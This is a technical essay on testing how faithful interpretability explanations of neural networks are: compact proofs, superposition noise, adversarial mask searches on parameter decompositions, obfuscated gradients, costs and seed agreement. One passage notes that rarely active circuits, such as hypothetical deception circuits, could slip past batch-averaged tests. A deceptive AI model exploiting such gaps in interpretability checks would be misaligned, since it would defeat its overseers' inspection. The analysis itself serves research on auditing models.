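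Judging an explanation by its bound also requires considering the length of the proof, since running the model on every sequence gives the best bound of all. For proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter on models that fitted the explanation more closely. Gross and colleagues measured this fit by how much of the attention pattern the size of the number alone could account for. This trend supports using the bound to grade explanations, at least on a model this simple.

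### Errors without structure

Gross and colleagues had trouble bounding the small errors left by approximation. Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. Simplifying the product introduces only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying takes less computation, but the proof must then allow for the separate errors combining in the most harmful way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof could guarantee only a trivial accuracy.

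In the real model, these errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but the explanation doesn't account for this, and there may be no short reason for it. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate the effect of typical errors instead of the worst ones. That might give more realistic numbers, but they would no longer be guaranteed.

Later work has extended the approach to other small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) wrote compact proofs for models trained on group operations. A more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticizes an earlier account of an MLP for listing the MLP's output for every input, because such a list compresses nothing and becomes infeasible for larger inputs.

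Researchers wrote these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a more general procedure based on a crosscoder, which reconstructs a model's activations at many layers from one shared set of features. The proof bounds the reconstruction error layer by layer:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the error bound at layer $l$, $K_l$ is the most the layer can amplify a difference in its input, and $t_l$ is the new error the layer adds. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bound was informative within a single MLP layer but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

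Much of the new error in an MLP layer arises because several features affect the same neuron, but the proof accounts for only the strongest one. Training the crosscoder to avoid this overlap raised the strongest feature's average share of the input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. In the second layer, with a moderate penalty on overlap, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, up from 10% without the penalty. A stronger penalty raised the share further, but the full reconstruction then recovered only half as much of the model's performance as before.

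## When the adversary rejects a faithful explanation

A search over masks can reject a faithful explanation by making small errors add up when they mostly cancel out in the real model. Errors add up in much the same way in the proofs of Gross and colleagues.

### More circuits than neurons

The small contributions exist because a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is possible in principle by constructing a one-layer MLP that checks, for every pair of *m* features, whether both are present. The number of neurons grows only as about *m*^(2/3), while the number of pairs grows as *m*². With extra layers that correct errors, a deep network of width *d* can emulate a circuit of width about *d*^1.5.

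Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, calculate how much noise such an arrangement produces. They pack $T$ circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, into a network with $D$ neurons per layer. The circuits have to share neurons because $Td$ is larger than $D$, and at most $z$ of them are active on any input. Some of the signal from an active circuit leaks into idle circuits that share its neurons. The weights of the idle circuits are still in the network, so the next layer processes the leaked signal and returns part of it to the active circuits as noise. In the second layer, the typical error in an active circuit is on the order of

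$$\sqrt{\frac{z\,T\,d^2}{D^2}}$$

relative to a signal of size 1, and it grows slowly with depth. If 1,000 circuits of four neurons each share 1,000 neurons per layer, and two are active at a time, the error is about 0.18. It grows only with the square root of $T$ because the authors assume that the errors from different circuits are uncorrelated. They warn that errors from circuits with similar functions can add up systematically.

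*Block structured computation in superposition* is skeptical of any construction with such noise in its intermediate layers and looks for ones with zero error. It tests a construction that fits 16,384 circuits of width 8 into a single layer of about 1,280 neurons. If trained networks work this way, an adversary may have less noise to exploit. But even with zero total error, individual idle parts could still make nonzero contributions that cancel out.

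There is some evidence of interference in a trained transformer. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) rewrites a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to an output favors "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. When the researchers removed the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output, the loss rose by only 0.01. However, they removed these connections all together, and an adversary that removed only some of them might do more damage.

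### Ten thousand small contributions

Suppose 10,000 idle parts each add +0.001 or −0.001 to an output, with a random sign on each input. Their total is typically about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1 in size. If the rest of the model contributes 2, an explanation can leave out all 10,000 parts and still predict the output well.

An adversary that attacks one input can keep the roughly 5,000 parts that are positive on that input and remove the others. The remaining parts add up to about 5, which is as large as the error from splitting the +5 and −5 components in the earlier example. The size of the error therefore doesn't distinguish an explanation that omits two large components from one that omits thousands of negligible ones.

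Unlucky inputs do far less damage than an adversary does. If the total varies like a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest total among a million independent inputs is about 0.5. Linsefors and Bushnaq allow for unlucky inputs in a similar way when they estimate how many circuits a network can hold, but their estimate doesn't cover an adversary who chooses which parts to remove by sign.

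### One set of masks for a whole batch

To prevent this, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes the adversary give each piece the same source (the number from which its mask is calculated) on every input in a batch. The adversary can then no longer adjust its choices to each input's noise and has to find removals that do damage across the batch, which are more likely to expose systematic faults in the explanation.

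Consider the 10,000 parts again, now with a batch of 128 inputs and independent signs. Suppose the adversary tries to push the average output upwards. It keeps each part whose average contribution over the batch is positive and removes the rest. Most of these averages are close to zero, because a part that is positive on one input is often negative on another. With $n$ parts of size $c$ and a large batch of $B$ inputs, the adversary gains about

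$$\frac{n\,c}{\sqrt{2\pi B}} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 0.001}{\sqrt{2\pi \times 128}} \approx 0.35.$$

The shared masks reduce the effect of the noise to about a fourteenth of what it was, but a defect that affects all 128 inputs in the same way still produces an error of 5.

This calculation is approximate because the real adversary maximizes KL divergence, which is positive whichever way the output moves, so the adversary can gain by raising some outputs and lowering others. For any pattern of raised and lowered outputs fixed in advance, the average shift under random signs is still 0.35. Choosing the most favorable pattern increases the shift somewhat, but by standard results on random matrices, its root mean square stays below about 0.55.

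KL divergence also widens the gap between noise and defects because it grows roughly with the square of a small shift in the logit difference. In the earlier example, where the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 2, lowering it by 0.35 gives a divergence of about 0.007, while lowering it by 5 gives about 2.3.

The batch has to grow with the number of idle parts. Suppose there are a million parts of size 0.0001 instead of 10,000 parts of size 0.001. Their typical total is still 0.1, but an adversary with 128 inputs can now gain 3.5. Bringing that back down to 0.35 would take a batch of 12,800. A batch size that works for a small model may therefore be too small to limit this noise in a larger one.

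A further check is to apply the adversary's masks to new inputs. If the gain of 0.35 came from independent noise, the same masks would produce an average gain of about zero on another batch. A shared defect would still produce an error of 5. This check requires no further optimization, so it takes much less compute than a larger search.

Bushnaq's team compares its rule to universal adversarial perturbations, which apply one change to many inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that adding the same tiny change to every image could make an image classifier mislabel most natural images. Such changes also worked well on other networks. The researchers concluded that the boundaries between a classifier's categories have a similar shape around different images. So an attack that succeeds on many inputs probably exploits some shared structure.

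That structure isn't necessarily a fault in the explanation. The image classifiers had a systematic weakness even though no explanation was being tested. A shared mask might likewise put a network into a state it never enters in normal use, and so damage many outputs even if the explanation is right about normal use. Sharing masks across a batch makes random noise a less likely cause of failure, but doesn't rule out failures caused by these abnormal states.

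### Splitting one mechanism into several pieces

A test can also be too strict because it divides a mechanism too finely. Suppose one weight matrix passes on the counts of opening and closing brackets, and a later layer subtracts one from the other. A rank-one piece can carry only one number, so the decomposition needs two pieces. In a passage with three of each bracket, the difference is 0, so removing the whole mechanism changes nothing.

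If the whole mechanism shares one mask $m$, the difference is $3m - 3m$, which is 0 for any $m$. If each piece has its own mask, the difference is $3m_1 - 3m_2$, which the adversary can set anywhere from −3 to 3. The adversary gains more freedom as the mechanism gets larger. With ten pieces, it has 1,024 ways to keep or remove them separately, but only two if it must keep or remove them all together.

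Sharing masks across a batch does not help here. If every passage in the batch has balanced brackets, removing the closing count shifts the difference in the same direction on all of them, so the test will treat this as a systematic fault.

Whether the rejection is wrong depends on what the researcher counts as one mechanism. Someone could argue that the model does use the comparison in this passage and that its result happens to be 0, so both pieces belong in the explanation. If the aim is instead to list the mechanisms that change the output, leaving out the comparison is reasonable.

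Turner and colleagues found a similar arrangement in their one-layer transformer. Information about token position reaches one feature both directly and through attention. The two contributions almost cancel, so their sum is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature. Someone who treats the two routes as a unit sees a small constant offset. But if an adversary could block one route without the other, the remaining signal would vary with position and might activate the feature in the wrong places.

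A pass is more informative than a failure in such cases. If every combination of small pieces can be removed without harm, so can every group made from them, but removing whole groups may still be harmless even when removing some combination of pieces is not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that nobody knows yet whether this extra strictness causes substantial problems in practice.

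The paper suggests grouping the pieces during training, so that the adversary can treat each group as one component. At present, pieces are grouped only after training, based on how often they are important at the same token position. A setting called α determines how readily pieces merge. With 10,000 groups, an approximate rule merges two equally common pieces at α = 1 if each is important at least 13% of the time that the other is. At α = 60, the threshold is about 90%. The team did not tune α carefully. The grouping method also ignores links between positions, so it may never group the query and key pieces of an induction head, which can act at different tokens.

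Grouping can also hide real faults, as merging the +5 and −5 components would. Researchers should therefore merge two pieces because of how they behave on inputs where they matter, not because merging improves the score.

### Requiring robustness to every mask

The strictest position is that an explanation should survive every mask that its causal importances permit. The main argument is that removing a part should not matter if the part is unimportant. This standard also doesn't require anyone to judge which removals are realistic.

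Bushnaq's team partly accepts the argument. They think the idle circuits are "somewhat" involved in computing the output, so an explanation that omits them is not completely faithful. On this reading, when the adversary lines up the noise, it finds a real, though extremely unusual, way in which the discarded parts affect the output.

The objection is that no short explanation could meet this standard in a network with a lot of interference. In the example with 10,000 idle parts, suppose a researcher wants to limit the worst error on a single input to 0.5. The adversary must then be limited to 500 positive and 500 negative parts. The explanation would have to protect the other 9,000, even though all 10,000 together normally change the output by only 0.1. A reader would learn little about what the model is doing from such a long explanation.

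This objection does not apply to every failure under a strong attack. Bushnaq's team does not aim for complete robustness, but suspects that decompositions could be substantially more robust than its own.

### Requiring robustness to realistic masks

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests a more practical standard. An explanation needs to be faithful under the removals someone might want to make when studying or editing the model, on the inputs where the results would matter.

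The paper's example is an edit that erases some of a model's knowledge of biology. The editor removes pieces that are important in biology texts but not elsewhere, and wants the model to behave as before on other subjects. Because the editor did not choose the pieces to exploit the noise on an unrelated text, such as a recipe, removing 1,000 of the idle parts from the earlier example typically changes the recipe's output by about 0.03 (0.001 × √1,000). Even if the mask happened to match the noise on one recipe, the edit would disrupt the model's behavior only there. If the decomposition had a systematic defect, the same edit could change the model's answers on many unrelated subjects.

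By this standard, an explanation that omits the idle circuits is mostly faithful. It is far shorter than the full explanation and makes nearly the same predictions in almost every case that matters.

A removal that no person would pick by hand may still occur in practice. People may use an explanation in unforeseen ways, and some will choose their edits by optimization, as in Goodfire's experiment with German. An optimizer given only a few examples can fit an edit to noise in those examples, much as an adversary would.

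The best objection, though, concerns real mechanisms that are rarely used. Under the batch rule, the adversary looks for masks with a large average effect, and a mechanism that matters on very few inputs barely changes the average. In the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the critic who raised the problem of deception guessed that the relevant circuits might be useful on about 1 in 10,000 tokens of pretraining text. A batch of 128 passages of 512 tokens would contain six or seven such tokens. If the explanation failed completely on them, with a divergence of 2.3 each, the average divergence would rise by only 0.0002. For a mechanism needed on 1 in 10 million tokens, most batches would contain no relevant tokens.

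Researchers who know what they are looking for can fill a batch with inputs that trigger the mechanism, so the defect affects the whole batch and stays large. But similar inputs may also have similar noise, which averages out less. If the 128 inputs fall into eight groups and the signs are identical within each group, the adversary's gain from noise rises from 0.35 to about 1.4. A batch therefore needs inputs that share the mechanism under study but differ in other respects. Researchers can't choose such a batch in advance for an unknown mechanism. Reporting the worst inputs along with the average would help only if the batch contained an input that triggers the mechanism.

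### Presuming that noise is independent

A third approach is to estimate how much the discarded parts matter, without assuming the worst. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, develop the idea at the Alignment Research Center, a research organization that works on AI alignment. Their starting point is that people often treat two quantities as unrelated until they find a reason not to:

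$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average value. For example, about 1 in ln *N* of the whole numbers up to *N* are prime. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs would consist of two primes. Mathematicians have since found corrections that raise this estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning gives the same first estimate for *x* and *x* + 1, but there it is badly wrong, because one of the two numbers is always even. The presumption is therefore only a default, and a good argument can overturn it.

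For the idle parts, the mean square of the total is the sum of their squared sizes plus a term for every pair of parts. If the signs are independent, the pair terms average zero, which leaves 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01 and a typical total of 0.1. To reject the explanation, a critic would have to show why the contributions, or someone's choice of removals, should be correlated. The critic could point out that +5 and −5 always occur together, but listing the parts that happen to be positive on one input would not give a reason to expect correlation.

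This approach matches the intuition that noise should not count against an explanation, but a small correlation can make the estimate badly wrong. If the signs of each pair of parts had a correlation of only 0.01, the typical total would be about 1.0 instead of 0.1. A researcher examining pairs of parts would need tens of thousands of inputs to detect this correlation. Measuring the total directly would reveal it with far fewer, so researchers should check the estimate against real removals wherever possible.

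Nobody has a general procedure for making these estimates either. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good one should have and know of none that satisfies them all. The simplest candidate treats every step of a computation as independent. On a small logic circuit with three inputs, it estimates the probability of an output of 1 as 30/64 instead of the true 1/4, because two intermediate steps share an input. A more elaborate candidate tracks chosen correlations, but it often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

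An adversary can also mislead this approach by choosing which true facts to reveal. Suppose someone proves that A = 1 in the sum A + B + C, where each term is +1 or −1 and nothing is known about B and C. The best estimate of the sum rises from 0 to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Similarly, revealing only the 5,000 positive idle parts could move an estimate of the idle parts' total to 5. A usable procedure would have to resist such selective evidence, and Christiano and colleagues treat this as part of the open problem.

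Interference in trained networks also may not be independent enough for the presumption to work. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained pairs of small networks from different random starting points. The weights that served the task were similar in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. This supports calling the interference weights noise, but it doesn't establish that those within one network are unrelated to each other. In networks trained for longer, the interference became more structured. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference when checking whether a model is aligned with human intentions, but they are not fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples.

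*Lurking in the Noise* argues that training optimizes whatever an explanation leaves out, including the part that looks like noise. If so, small contributions may help the model in ways nobody has noticed. Results from the one-layer transformer give this argument some support. Turner and colleagues found no clean division between connections that affect the output and connections that do not. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, tens of percent reduced the loss by a statistically detectable amount, though usually a small one. Treating everything below some threshold as noise would therefore discard some contributions that help the model. Bushnaq's team suggests ranking pieces by how much they matter, so a reader could choose between a short, approximate explanation and a longer, more accurate one.

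## How stable the verdict is and what it costs

The same decomposition can pass or fail an adversarial test depending on how long the optimizer searches for damaging masks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* showed this by attacking its finished decomposition with searches of five different lengths. Each search used a batch of 128 passages of 512 tokens and gave each piece the same source (the number that sets its mask) in every passage.

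### Divergence by number of steps

The last column of the table gives $e^{-D}$ for each divergence $D$. This is the average ratio of the masked model's probability for a token to the original model's, taken as a geometric mean weighted by the original probabilities.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence | Share of original probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2% |
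| 160 | 25.3 | 1 in 90 billion |
| 320 | 40.2 | 1 in 300 quadrillion |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. The actual figure is that maximum minus the entropy (the average uncertainty) of the original predictions, or about 8 if the entropy is close to the model's loss of 2.71. After 160 steps, the masked model is far worse than a uniform guess because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens.

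As a second reference point, the team at Goodfire set all the model's weight matrices to zero, which gave a divergence of about 67. The divergence is probably so high because the model uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. With nothing in between, it would mostly predict that the current token repeats.

Text generated under the 20-step masks is still partly coherent. The divergence rises by another 15 between 160 and 320 steps, so the worst permitted masks may do more damage. Some of the damage may come from interference noise instead of systematic faults. Applying the same masks to a new batch would help separate the two, but the team does not report doing so.

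### What the number of steps leaves out

A claim of robustness to 20 steps means little without the step size. The earlier model's output is 2 + 5(*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the masks of two discarded components. If both masks start at 0.5 and the optimizer moves each by about the learning rate at every step, 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 take the masks to 0.7 and 0.3, and the error is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, they reach 1 and 0, and the error is 5. But with very large steps, the search may jump over a partial removal that does more damage than a full one.

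The VPD team's rule of thumb is that the number of steps times the learning rate should be about 2. Under that rule, the learning rate would be 0.1 for the 20-step search and about 0.006 for the 320-step search, and the longer searches would do more damage because they tune the masks more finely. But the published results give only the number of steps, so a reader cannot tell whether the team followed the rule here.

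The result also depends on the number of starting points. If one search in ten finds a damaging set of masks, ten searches from independent starting points have a 65% chance of finding at least one such set, and fifty have a 99.5% chance. Researchers should report the highest divergence from these searches, because the average would mostly reflect the searches that failed.

The adversary can choose more numbers when it shares its sources less widely. With one source per piece for the whole batch, it chooses about 39,000 numbers. With a separate source for each piece at every token position, it chooses about 20 million, and if each passage also has separate sources, it chooses 2.5 billion. A divergence of 0.83 is better evidence of robustness if the adversary could choose 20 million numbers than if it could choose 39,000. The VPD paper's notation suggests that positions share sources in the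 evaluation, as passages do, but the paper does not state this explicitly.

The paper also does not state how many steps the new adversary took to reach its divergence of 0.93 at the end of training. That is higher than the 0.83 after 20 steps, but the difference could come from the search length, step size or choice of passages.

### When the search is too weak

A weak search leads to false acceptance because the optimizer misses damaging masks that exist. Researchers had the same problem earlier with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many defenses seemed to withstand gradient-based attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine such defenses from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradients useless to the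 attacker. The harmful inputs still existed, and attacks designed to get around the obfuscation could find them.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three types of obfuscated gradient, and each could affect a search over masks.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because some step of the computation is not differentiable. A test that rounds every mask to 0 or 1 has this problem, since a small change to a mask usually doesn't change the rounded value. VPD avoids it by letting masks vary continuously.

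At every step, VPD's training masks a random subset of the weight matrices and uses new text. This makes the gradients stochastic, so they give a noisy estimate of which way to move the sources of the adversary that VPD carries over between batches.

Gradients can also explode or vanish. Suppose an attention head scores token A 10 points higher than token B, so B gets only 0.005% of the attention. One query piece contributes 12 points to this difference, and the other pieces contribute −2. The gradient at the full mask predicts that removing the query piece would raise B's share by about 0.05 percentage points, but B's share would actually rise to 88%. The VPD team warns that gradient-based estimates of how one piece influences another can be too low for the same reason. In training, VPD's adversary uses the Adam optimizer, which reduces the problem by scaling the steps for each source separately,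 so even a tiny gradient can move a source if it keeps pointing in the same direction.

An adversary can also get stuck at a low peak during training. Suppose the divergence depends on a single source, with a low peak of 0.1 when the source is 0.8, a high peak of 3 when the source is 0, and a dip at 0.6. An adversary at 0.8 will stay there, because any small move reduces the divergence. The training loss is then only 0.1 and doesn't reflect the higher peak, so training may never remove that peak. A new search from a random point reaches the higher peak if it starts below 0.6, which happens 60% of the time. With four new searches, at least one reaches it 97% of the time.

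Because of this risk, the VPD team evaluates the finished decomposition with new adversaries. The divergence was 0.57 with the stored adversary and 0.93 with the new one, but this gap does not prove that trapping happened.

A new adversary may also miss certain failures. If it starts from random masks, it starts in a region where the random-mask loss has already trained the decomposition to match the model, and a short search might end before it gets far from there. This could explain why divergence rises slowly up to 80 steps and then jumps by 160, but the finer tuning that smaller steps allow could also explain it.

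*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes a common check for obfuscated gradients, which compares attacks that have full access to the network with black-box attacks that do not. If the black-box attacks succeed where the others fail, the gradients are probably misleading. A similar check for masks would compare the gradient search with searches that use no gradients. Random masks give VPD a divergence of 0.24, well below the 0.83 from 20 gradient steps, so this comparison shows no sign of misleading gradients. But random sampling is a weak attack, and a better check would change groups of masks by trial and error and keep the changes that increase the divergence.

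Even a better check would not be conclusive. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes treating five common signs of obfuscated gradients as a sufficient test, because some defenses with obfuscated gradients don't show these signs. For VPD, the longer searches kept finding more damaging masks, which shows that the gradients contain useful information. There may still be damaging masks that no gradient search has reached.

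### What the adversary adds to the cost

VPD's main run took 400,000 training steps with a batch size of 64, or about 13 billion tokens, compared with about 52 billion for training the original model. The decomposition covers only the 28 million parameters outside the embedding matrix, according to the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

Each training step needs one forward and backward pass through the masked model for the random-mask loss, which helps keep training from stalling. The adversary adds three more such passes. By a rough count based on the published dimensions, these add only about 60% to the total computation, because the network that predicts causal importances is very large and runs only once per step. The whole decomposition took about four times as much computation as training the original model, by the same count.

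Starting a new 20-step search at every training step would roughly triple the computation of the actual run, and a 160-step search would multiply it by about 18. The stored adversary avoids this extra computation but needs about 15 gigabytes of memory. It has about 1.3 billion sources, and Adam keeps two running averages for each one, with every number taking four bytes.

Running the search for 320 steps on one batch after training means processing about 21 million tokens, counting repeats, while the masked passes during training process about 52 billion. Saving compute is therefore not a good reason to stop the final test at 20 steps.

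The VPD paper does not report GPU hours. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives a rough sense of scale, though for a different method and different models. It reports that training a transcoder on a single layer usually took about three hours on one Nvidia H200 data-center GPU. Tuning can take much more compute than a single run, and all the training runs and searches for good settings on one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took about 300 hours.

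VPD also needs a lot of tuning. Three settings usually require the most work:

- The weight on the importance term. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly. If it is too low, too many pieces are active at once.
- The main learning rate, which applies to the pieces and the importance predictor.
- The adversary's learning rate. The best value depends on the main learning rate, so researchers cannot tune the two independently.

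An adversary with a low learning rate may fall behind as the decomposition changes, which would make the training loss look better than it should. One with a high learning rate may overshoot damaging masks. In the main run, the adversary's learning rate stayed at 0.01 after a short warm-up, while the main learning rate fell from 0.00005 to a tenth of that.

Larger models will probably need a larger importance predictor, and deeper ones may need more adversarial steps at a lower learning rate. The team nevertheless called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for use at scale in its announcement. Cao and colleagues found near-chance interpretability scores on two larger models, which is a reason to doubt that claim. But they trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens, compared with 13 billion in the original run, so longer training might have improved the scores.

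### Agreement between random seeds

A decomposition also depends on its random starting point. To measure this, the VPD team trained several decompositions that differed only in their random seeds. For each vector in one run, they found the vector in another run with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the table, the input vector of a VPD piece is its $v$ and the output vector is its $u$.

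| Method | Mean best-match similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, input vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD, output vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD, input or output vectors before training | 0.13 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on local error | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on local error | 0.61 |

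VPD's vectors agree far more than untrained vectors do, but much less than those of transcoders trained on local error. The score for whole rank-one pieces is especially low, mostly because it multiplies the similarity of their input vectors by the similarity of their output vectors (0.52 × 0.48 ≈ 0.25).

An average of 0.28 could mean that about a quarter of the pieces reappear almost exactly and the rest do not, or that every piece has only a weak match. In the first case, researchers could trust the pieces that reappear and treat the others with caution. The paper reports only the averages, so it does not show which case is closer to the truth.

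The training objective seems to matter a lot. Per-layer transcoders score 0.81 when trained to reproduce each layer's output, but only 0.44 when trained to reproduce the model's final output. Many different internal changes can leave the final output the same, so end-to-end training allows runs to differ more. VPD also trains on the final output, and its scores are close to those of the end-to-end transcoders. The team does not normally train VPD to match the hidden activations, because a perfect match would also reproduce interference noise that doesn't affect the output.

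No experiment isolates the adversary's effect on agreement between seeds. That would require at least two runs without the adversary, and the team has published only one. Training against the worst masks could increase agreement by ruling out some unfaithful decompositions, or reduce it by making the optimization less stable.

Decompositions can be faithful even when they agree poorly. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix from earlier can be split along the coordinate axes or along the diagonals. If its inputs point in all directions equally often, both splits usually need two pieces per input, so neither is better. Yet the best match between the two splits for each input or output vector has a similarity of only 0.71.

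The VPD team thinks something similar may be true of real networks. A network may have many equally good, mechanistically faithful decompositions and no single correct one. The team considers agreement between seeds desirable but less important than faithfulness. Cao and colleagues also note that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions, but they treat this as a problem and use the model's activations to narrow the choice.

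If several decompositions are faithful, a claim about one piece needs more support than a good adversarial score. A researcher who says that a piece detects opening brackets should check whether other runs contain a similar piece, or a group of pieces that does the same job. The adversarial score may also vary between seeds, and the team has published the results at 20 to 320 steps for only one decomposition.

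### What a study should report

Goodfire has released its code and the trained decomposition, so other researchers can repeat the attacks and extend them. For an adversarial test to be repeatable from the written description alone, a study should report:

- which components the adversary controls, what range of masks it may use, and whether it can also mask the remainder of each weight matrix
- whether inputs and token positions share masks, along with the number and length of the inputs
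- the loss that the adversary maximizes, its optimizer, its learning rate and the number of steps
- how the search chooses its starting points, how many it tries, and whether the score is the highest or the average
- the divergence at several search lengths, continuing until it levels off or stating that it did not
- the divergence under random masks, with all discarded components removed, and for a uniform guess
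- the number of components that the explanation protects from the adversary, because protecting more of them makes the test easier to pass
- the results for several random seeds, and the computing time for both training and testing
- the most damaging masks and their effect on new inputs, so that others can confirm a failure without repeating the search
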